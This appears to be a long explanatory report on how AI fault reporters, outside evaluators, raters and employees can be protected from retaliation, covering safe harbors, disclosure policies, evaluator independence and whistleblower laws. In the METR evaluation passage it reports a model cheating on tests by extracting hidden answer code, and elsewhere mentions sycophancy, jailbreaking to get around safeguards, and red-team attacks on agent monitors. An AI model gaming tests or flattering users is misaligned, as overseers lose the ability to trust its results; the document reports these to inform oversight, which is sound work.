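Under a *legal* safe harbor, the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting faults. It treats their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers must report faults promptly, avoid harming other users, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for the agreed period.

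Under a *technical* safe harbor, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of people doing such research, and restores any account that it suspends by mistake. It can approve researchers in advance or let them appeal afterwards. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities or nonprofits choose which researchers to approve in advance. Each organisation would vouch for its own researchers, and the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation's access key. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

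Researchers need both promises because a developer that has agreed not to sue can still close an account. Suppose a researcher would lose 200 hours of work if her account were suspended, and testing for a certain fault carries a 5% risk of suspension. Her expected loss is 10 hours, and a promise not to sue doesn't change it. If an appeal would restore her account quickly enough that she lost only 16 hours, her expected loss would fall to 48 minutes.

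The legal promise carries less risk for the developer than the technical one. Someone who steals data or sells bomb instructions has broken the rules, so the promise doesn't cover them, and a court can decide this later from what they did. Suspensions can't always wait for such a decision, because an attacker who keeps an account for another week may get what they wanted in that time. A developer could therefore reasonably offer the legal safe harbor to everyone and limit the technical one to people whom a university or nonprofit has checked, though this would leave out independent testers such as Southen.

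A safe harbor also gives researchers little protection if the developer can decide afterwards that they were not acting in good faith. In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's policies covered only traditional security research and gave the company "final and sole discretion" over this question. A researcher who had embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill. No company's promise can protect a researcher from criminal charges. Generating certain images is illegal in some places, even as a test, and only a government can remove that risk.

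### From the first proposal to HackerOne's framework

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what these terms covered. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect people who research security flaws, but not those who research AI safety.

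Later that year, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from Section 1201, partly because it thought they often didn't need an exemption. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it concluded that three common methods do not by themselves break Section 1201: using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, opening new accounts after a ban, and evading limits on how quickly a user can send requests. On this reading, Southen did not break Section 1201 merely by returning to Midjourney under new accounts.

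The decision gives researchers an argument against some legal threats, but it is not a safe harbor. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias could still be liable under Section 1201, and the Copyright Office did not rule on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or on breach of contract. Midjourney could also still ban Southen again. Researchers can next ask for an exemption three years after the decision.

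A 2022 US Department of Justice policy has a similar gap. Under it, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Showing that a stranger can read other users' chats is clearly security research, but showing that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may not be, so researchers who study such bias can't be sure that the policy covers them.

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard flaw reports for general-purpose AI, legal protection for the people who write them, and a way to send each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw. The reporting system described earlier, with its six required fields, standardizes reports and sends them to those companies, but only developers and lawmakers can provide the legal protection.

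In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it (HackerOne, 2026). They also grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if someone else sues them over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

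HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* deals with two of the weaknesses in earlier policies. First, the organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field, although HackerOne names no judge to settle the dispute. Second, an organisation can't retroactively withdraw its protection from work that qualified. However, HackerOne's announced commitments do not include keeping a researcher's account open, so they provide a legal safe harbor but not a technical one.

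HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for security research by default in every new programme, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. When it announced the AI version, HackerOne named Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among its customers, but did not identify any of them as adopters. Organisations that opt in get a badge on their HackerOne page, so a researcher needs to look for it on the page of each company whose model she wants to test.

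The largest developers have their own rules. When CyberScoop covered HackerOne's announcement, Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to do only what was necessary to prove a vulnerability existed, and barred them from revealing it to anyone else without notice. Anthropic said that it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit security holes better than faults such as a model flattering its users, because there may be no single moment when the company has fixed such a fault and publication becomes safe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment on the framework.

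### Which faults companies want to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. A disclosure policy explains how outsiders can report a fault and which faults the company will consider. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for such reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI faults in their policies.

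The companies fell into three groups. Forty-six, typically model providers, were proactive, meaning they explained which AI faults people could report. Another 115 accepted reports but didn't mention AI. The remaining 103 were restrictive, meaning they rejected reports about AI or had no channel for reports. Ninety-six of these had no channel, so most of the group had probably not thought about the matter, rather than decided to turn researchers away.

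Policies that did deal with AI faults treated some kinds much more favourably than others.

| Kind of fault | How often companies accepted reports |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by sending it many questions | 90% |
| Fooling a model with subtly altered input | 80% |
| Hijacking a model with planted text | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Getting a model to ignore its rules (jailbreaking) | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

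Companies were most willing to accept reports of faults that resemble ordinary security problems and threaten the company itself. Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with 320 incidents from a public database and found that most incidents concerned the content of a model's output. The public is therefore most likely to encounter faults of this kind, but companies accept reports of them less readily than reports of any other kind.

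Safe harbors usually protect people who follow the company's disclosure policy. If that policy excludes invented facts, a researcher who studies them may get no protection, and she has to ask the company's permission or take the risk. The company is not threatening to punish people who report invented facts by excluding them. It may not want to pay a bounty for every factual error, and users can still press thumbs-down.

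### Laws that protect reviews

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives some protection to customers who criticise a product. It applies to standard contracts that a customer has no real chance to negotiate. Companies may not use such a contract to forbid reviews, charge a penalty for them or take ownership of what the reviewer writes. Any clause that does so is void, and the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can take action against the company. The Act covers performance assessments as well as ordinary reviews.

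Nothing in the Act excludes AI services. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and posts that it invents court cases, the developer can't enforce a clause that fines her for the post. Users with free accounts are less certain to have the same protection, because the Act refers to contracts that a company uses in selling or leasing its goods or services, and a developer could argue that it has sold them nothing.

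The Act protects the review but not necessarily the testing behind it. A term that forbids jailbreaking probably remains valid, because it restricts what users do with the model rather than what they write about it. Most developers also reserve a general right to close accounts. If a developer used that right to close a reviewer's account and gave no reason, the reviewer would have to show that the review was the cause. The Act also lets companies sue for defamation, although a reviewer who has told the truth should win.

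Researchers face a related problem when contracts forbid customers to publish test results. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, who published tests in the 1980s in which Oracle's database software did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing such results. If an AI developer put such a clause in its standard terms, the Act would probably make it void against an individual subscriber. It would not help a university or company that negotiated its own contract, because the Act protects individuals who had to accept a standard one. The customers best equipped to test a model thoroughly may therefore have the least protection when they publish the results.

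### Workers who have to use an employer's AI tool

The Consumer Review Fairness Act also excludes employment contracts, so it doesn't protect people who use an AI tool because their employer tells them to. Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts notes about patients, and a nurse notices that the drafts sometimes leave out allergies. The software company has no power over her, but the manager who chose the program may take her report as criticism or as a refusal to adapt, and could give her worse shifts or a poor appraisal. Such reprisals are hard to prove because managers have many other reasons to assign bad shifts or give poor appraisals.

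Compared with someone who uses a chatbot at home, the nurse has more to lose from reporting (*r*) and also more to gain (*v*). If a missing allergy harms a patient, she may get the blame for signing the note. But she can avoid this without reporting the fault by adding the missing allergy herself each time, which takes a few seconds and offends nobody. This protects her own patients, but a colleague who trusts the drafts may miss the next omission. The hospital sees accurate notes and few complaints, and may conclude that the program works well.

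Even if the software company offers a safe harbor, promising not to punish people who report faults, the hospital can still discipline the nurse for sending it an example, especially one that contains a patient's details. Labour law helps in some cases. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. It probably covers two nurses who complain together that correcting the drafts keeps them at work after their shifts, but it may not cover one nurse who says on her own behalf that the program writes badly.

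Health workers often have extra protection. California, for example, forbids hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. An office worker who complains that an AI tool invented figures for a sales report usually can't rely on such a law, because the error doesn't endanger patients.

The Midjourney and OpenAI cases are weak evidence of how often employees keep quiet, since neither Southen nor the nonprofits depended on the company for their wages. The hospital could look for unreported faults by comparing the program's drafts with the notes nurses sign. If nurses correct one draft in five but hardly ever complain, they are noticing faults that they don't report. The hospital would have to ask them whether they are afraid or just find it quicker to fix the draft, and a frightened nurse might not answer honestly.

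## Can evaluators report bad results when they depend on the developer?

A safe harbor can stop a developer from suing a researcher or closing her account, but it doesn't oblige the developer to work with her again. The developer chooses its outside testers, gives them access and sometimes money, may review what they write, and decides whether to invite them back. Paid raters and the developer's own staff also depend on the developer for their wages, directly or through a contractor.

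### Dependence without a threat

Suppose a testing firm earns $200,000 a year from one developer. It has a 90% chance of another contract after a mild report and a 70% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report therefore costs the firm an expected $40,000, although nobody has threatened it. The firm can avoid this loss without lying, because testing a model involves many judgement calls, such as how many attempts to allow and whether to describe a result as "notable" or "alarming". It can decide each of them in the developer's favour while believing it is being fair.

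The developer's choice of evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. If ten firms use different methods and seven would judge a model unsafe, a developer that knows their earlier work can hire one of the other three. The public then reads an honest outside report without learning that most firms would have disagreed with it.

Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors and, often, the agencies that rate their debt. The best causal evidence about this arrangement comes from factories in India.

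### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution during three visits a year and reported it to the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably took none.

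Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor it could not replace. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work, whereas the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

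Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
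| Readings of any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

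About six months after the last audits, average plant pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board kept its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

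Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

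In 2012, Gujarat's pollution board approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had funded the evaluation. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment.

### What carries over to AI testing

A government or an industry fund could copy the rules on assignment and payment. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one at random for each new model and pay a fixed fee. But 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Some of them specialise in one kind of risk, so the draw might be between only two or three. Developers also have more reason than textile plants to be careful about whom they let in, because they need to keep unreleased models secret.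 If they could reject evaluators on security grounds, they could use this to avoid strict ones. A limit of one rejection per model would reduce the problem.

AI tests are harder to recheck than chimney emissions. Two inspectors who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but an AI model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator runs and counts the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

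METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A less careful evaluator could have picked whichever one suited the client, without falsifying anything. A second evaluator could still check that the first had reported every run and followed scoring rules fixed in advance. This check would catch invented results, a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not a badly designed test.

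The threat of penalties gave the plants a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. But an AI developer usually decides for itself how to respond to a harsh evaluation.

### The terms on which outsiders test models

METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need the developers' money. It still needs their models, however. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

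To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. It published some embarrassing findings, including the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model under the same test setup. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

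METR also criticised Anthropic while working under similar terms. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but the review was published without redactions. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn, so its criticism in May didn't end the relationship.

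This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known organisation of its kind, and people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it. A small testing firm that loses a client can't count on the same attention.

In early 2026, METR tried a freer arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the published report, but they could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information. They could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

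METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to cuts and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator should leave out weak claims, but scrutinising flattering claims less than unflattering ones can bias the report. METR stood by its conclusions. Its account is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can soften a report without any threat or payment.

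Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, generally asks for payment at market rates. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome and excludes staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. Refusing such payments removes the most direct incentive to flatter the client. But unlike the Gujarat system, it leaves the client free to hire someone else next time.

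In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents. It planned to offer these products first to the companies leading the development or use of such agents. Some of these customers could be developers whose models Apollo tests, so it might lose a sale as well as a testing contract if it gave a harsh evaluation. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six.

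Government institutes have no contract to lose, because taxpayers fund them. Britain's AI Security Institute had built one of the world's largest teams for evaluating AI systems, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. But it has relied on developers to give it early access voluntarily. In May 2024, it published results for several large models but replaced their names with colours such as Red and Purple, so the public learned what AI models could do but nobody could use the results to choose between developers. Governments may also hesitate to offend a company whose investment they want.

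### Proposals for more independence

The developers' own proposals mostly leave them in charge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can confirm safety claims and add methodological independence. A developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can skip it for the model it is most worried about.

A simple reform would be for evaluators to state in every report who chose them, who paid, and who could cut the text. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, notes that evaluators' positions and interests differ, and proposes reporting principles for all of them. METR already discloses many of these details. Disclosure helps readers judge how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make it safer for the evaluator to write a harsh one. Giving developers a narrower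 right of review would make it safer. METR wants developers to be able to remove sensitive information but not to have a general veto, and it wants to be able to say when they have removed something.

Apollo Research proposes placing evaluators inside the developer, with the same access as employees, and publishing reports on specific safety claims. In September 2026, it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR has tried short versions of embedded evaluation. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

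Working inside a company gives evaluators more to report but could make it harder to be critical. After months beside the developer's engineers, an evaluator may start to see problems as the engineers do, or not want to embarrass them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat auditors made only brief visits, so the experiment can't show whether independent pay and rechecks would keep evaluators impartial after months with a developer. Rotating evaluators regularly might help, though each new one would have to learn the developer's systems.

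### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena's private tests of unreleased models, described earlier, also let a developer get a flattering result by running many tests and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of companies had been testing many versions privately and publishing only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

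Luck alone gives such a developer an advantage. Suppose it submits ten identical copies of a model, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 15 points too high. In the paper's simulation, testing ten different versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests instead of half. The researchers then submitted several versions of their own to the real leaderboard and found that doing so could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

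Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that it had published its private testing policy in 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that a developer who submits fewer models isn't being treated unfairly. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

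The reply is reasonable on equal treatment, but open rules don't remove the statistical problem, and a large company can afford to train more versions than a small one. New votes after the release gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer picked a version whose style Arena's voters like. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower.

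Even if every voter on the leaderboard had been honest and unafraid, the published ranking would still have favoured the companies that tested the most versions. Readers would need to know how many versions each developer tried, and ideally all the scores.

### Raters under contract

Paid raters have less reason than testing firms to inflate their scores, because their hourly pay doesn't depend on whether the model does well, and some don't know whose model it is. Secrecy agreements mainly restrict what raters can do after scoring. A rater who sees the same dangerous answer every day can mark it down, but can't warn the public if nobody fixes it.

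Raters who complain about their work can also easily lose their jobs. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters judged and improved answers from Google's AI products, had dismissed more than 200 people the previous month during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Raters whom GlobalLogic employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, saying they had lost their jobs for speaking up, one of them about pay. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

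The dispute is weak evidence that raters suffer for giving bad ratings, because the workers had complained about their jobs, not the model. Wired also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train an automatic system to replace them, which could also explain the dismissals. But the case shows how little protection a rater has. Google could end the work without employing or dismissing anyone, and GlobalLogic had a large client to please. Many raters elsewhere are self-employed, so the National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover them.

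A developer that wanted to hear what its raters think could let them write to it without going through the contractor. It would also have to exempt reports of safety problems from the secrecy agreements, because otherwise a rater who gets no reply could not report the problem to anyone else.

### Developers' own staff

Employees know the most about a developer's models, but they also have the most to lose by speaking out. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade disclosing its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now holds the independent seat on Apollo's board, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. After Vox's report,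 it removed the condition and released most former employees from their promises.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. For someone with $2 million in shares, a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $100,000, far more than most people would pay to criticise a former employer. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff could easily have assumed they were satisfied.

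Surveys of current employees can go wrong in less obvious ways. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff for its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to Anthropic's decision on whether the model had reached a higher level of danger. The most reassuring answer to the key question was that such a replacement was unlikely within three months, meaning a chance below 50%. METR points out that someone who chose this answer might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

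Five of the 16 participants first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic then messaged them directly to ask what they had meant, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to correct its account of that missing answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it read only summaries of the exchanges.

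Asking only these five to explain themselves could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose four people misread the question, so that two sound too worried and two sound too calm. The follow-up would correct only the answers that sound too worried. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning everyone. It could also have garbled the answers (adding known random noise so that no answer exposes the person who gave it), so that it couldn't single out the worried people.

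Some employees take their doubts to journalists instead. Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Staff also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

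The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few disgruntled people have these doubts, but the article can't show what share of staff have them, because some sources worked outside the two companies and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources' anonymity also doesn't prove that they feared retaliation for criticising the company. An employee who describes an unreleased model is probably breaking a confidentiality agreement, and would want to hide that even from a tolerant employer.

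Employees can be open about the dangers of AI in general. In August 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter concerned the whole industry, whereas the people who spoke to Mills criticised particular companies' models and executives. Signing a letter that one's employer supports carries little risk, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how safe employees feel criticising their own company.

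### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

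If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps with the problem Southen faced with Midjourney, where only the company knew why it had acted.

The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to journalists, so it would not have protected Mills's sources for talking to her. It also doesn't cover the company's contractors, such as a rater employed by a firm like GlobalLogic. It probably wouldn't have protected the OpenAI testers who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, since they hadn't identified a catastrophic danger. Another California law protects employees generally when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, but a model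 can be unreliable or flattering without breaking any law.

The European Union protects more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The directive protects employees, former employees, self-employed workers and the staff of contractors and subcontractors. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, and the European Commission runs an online channel that accepts anonymous reports about general-purpose AI models. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. As in California's general law, the report must concern a breach of the law, so a rater who merely thinks a model gives poor medical advice may not qualify.

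US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. It would protect reports about violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Workers could not sign these rights away, so an agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 would not prevent such a report.

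Outside evaluators are harder to protect with laws written for employees. A METR researcher works for METR, so SB 53 does not protect her if she reveals a finding that a developer has blocked. The EU directive might, because it covers people who learn of a breach through their work with another organisation, and it forbids reprisals such as blacklisting them or cancelling a contract early. But a developer can normally let the contract run out and then choose another evaluator.

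## Can reports be collected so that the reporter cannot be singled out?

Whistleblower laws apply after someone has retaliated, and the victim usually has to show why it happened. Another approach is to collect reports so that the developer or employer is unsure whom to punish. Removing the reporter's name is the simplest method, but it often fails. Economists have designed surveys that mix false complaints with real ones, and American aviation has long collected confidential reports through a third party.

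### What a report reveals without a name

A description of a fault in an AI model can identify the person who found it. Suppose a tester reports anonymously that a chatbot gives the wrong insulin dose when asked in Welsh. If the developer keeps logs of conversations, it can search them for Welsh questions about insulin and may find only one account. If it gave an unreleased model to only four outside firms and one of them specialises in medicine, it may be able to tell which firm sent the report without searching. A vaguer complaint, such as that the chatbot was rude, could have come from thousands of people, but it would help the developer much less.

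*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standard reports avoid free text and proposes categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. "Medical error, May" might describe fifty people's complaints, but no engineer could reproduce the fault from that label. The paper therefore suggests different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing a fault and for a court case.

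A third party could keep the detail and still make the tester harder to find. It could reproduce the insulin error with its own account and wording, then send the developer that version. The tester's original conversation would remain in the logs, but the developer would have less to search for.

Sometimes the response to a report exposes the reporter. If only one nurse on a ward uses a program to draft notes, and the hospital suspends the program the day after she complains confidentially, her manager can guess who complained without seeing the complaint.

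### Why the response should be partly random

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) analysed this problem as a game between three parties. An agent may misbehave, a monitor sees what the agent does, and a principal uses the monitor's reports to decide when to intervene. With AI, these could be a developer, an outside tester and a regulator. The regulator can't verify the tester's report, and the developer can threaten to retaliate against the tester if the regulator intervenes.

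If the regulator intervenes after every complaint and at no other time, the developer knows from any intervention that the tester complained. The developer can then threaten to punish her if the regulator intervenes, and not otherwise, so she can avoid punishment by keeping quiet. If the threat works, she doesn't complain, the regulator never intervenes, and the developer never has to carry out the threat.

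Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making intervention depend less closely on the report. Suppose 20 developers each have one tester, and four testers complain. The regulator inspects those four developers and also picks four of the other 16 at random, so only half of the inspections follow a complaint. A developer that punished its tester after any inspection would be as likely to punish a silent tester as one who complained. Silence also protects testers less, because their developers still have a one-in-four chance of being inspected.

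Random inspections cost money and inconvenience developers nobody has complained about. With AI models, though, they are still useful because an inspector may find faults that no tester reported.

### Adding noise to the answers

Garbling applies the same idea to the records. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 paid raters whether they have seen a serious fault in a model. The computer records every "fault" answer correctly, but changes each "no fault" answer to "fault" with probability 0.2. If 200 raters answer "fault" and 800 answer "no fault", the computer changes about 160 of the 800, so about 360 of the 1,000 records, or 36%, are "fault".

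Anyone who knows the rate of garbling can calculate the share of raters who really answered "fault". If that share is *s*, the recorded share is *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*). The recorded share is 0.36, so *s* is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 20%. But only 200 of the 360 recorded complaints are genuine, so a manager who sees a complaint next to a rater's name can be no more than 56% sure that the rater made it.

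*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) models how garbling affects the decision to report. Suppose a rater who has seen a fault values speaking up at 3 and a response to her complaint at 5. She puts the expected harm from retaliation at 10 if the manager is certain the complaint is hers. Asked directly, she gets 3 + 5 − 10 = −2 from reporting and 0 from keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet. With garbling, suppose the expected harm falls in line with the manager's certainty, to 5.6. Reporting is now worth 3 + 5 − 5.6 = 2.4. If she answers "no fault", there is still a 20% chance that the computer records a complaint, so that answer is worth 0.2 × (5 − 5.6), or about −0.1, and she does better by reporting.

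The protection depends on how many raters complain. If only 2% answer "fault", about 9% of the recorded complaints are genuine, so a lone critic is well hidden. If 60% do, 88% of the recorded complaints are genuine, and the raters have to rely more on their numbers, since a contractor can't easily dismiss most of its workforce.

### The experiment with garment workers

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 employees. Its senior managers wanted to learn how supervisors treated workers, but workers in the industry have precarious jobs and little legal recourse. In an earlier survey conducted outside the workplace, 20% of garment workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, while only 1% said they had experienced it.

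Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers from two of the company's factories outside working hours. They surveyed 2,245 people from 112 production teams. The analysis covers only 2,143 of them, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for garbling. The interviewers read out lists of acts that counted as threats, physical harassment or sexual harassment. For each list, workers said whether their supervisor had done any of these things to them against their will in the past year, without having to say which one.

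The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to garbling. For the second group, the system selected two in every ten records in advance and set them to "yes" whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this first and asked two questions to check that workers had understood. The researchers also varied whether interviewers began with a friendly chat about family and hobbies, and whether they asked workers to name their team and supervisor.

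| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The researchers used the formula above to remove the false complaints from these increases. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because hardly anyone reported these when asked directly.

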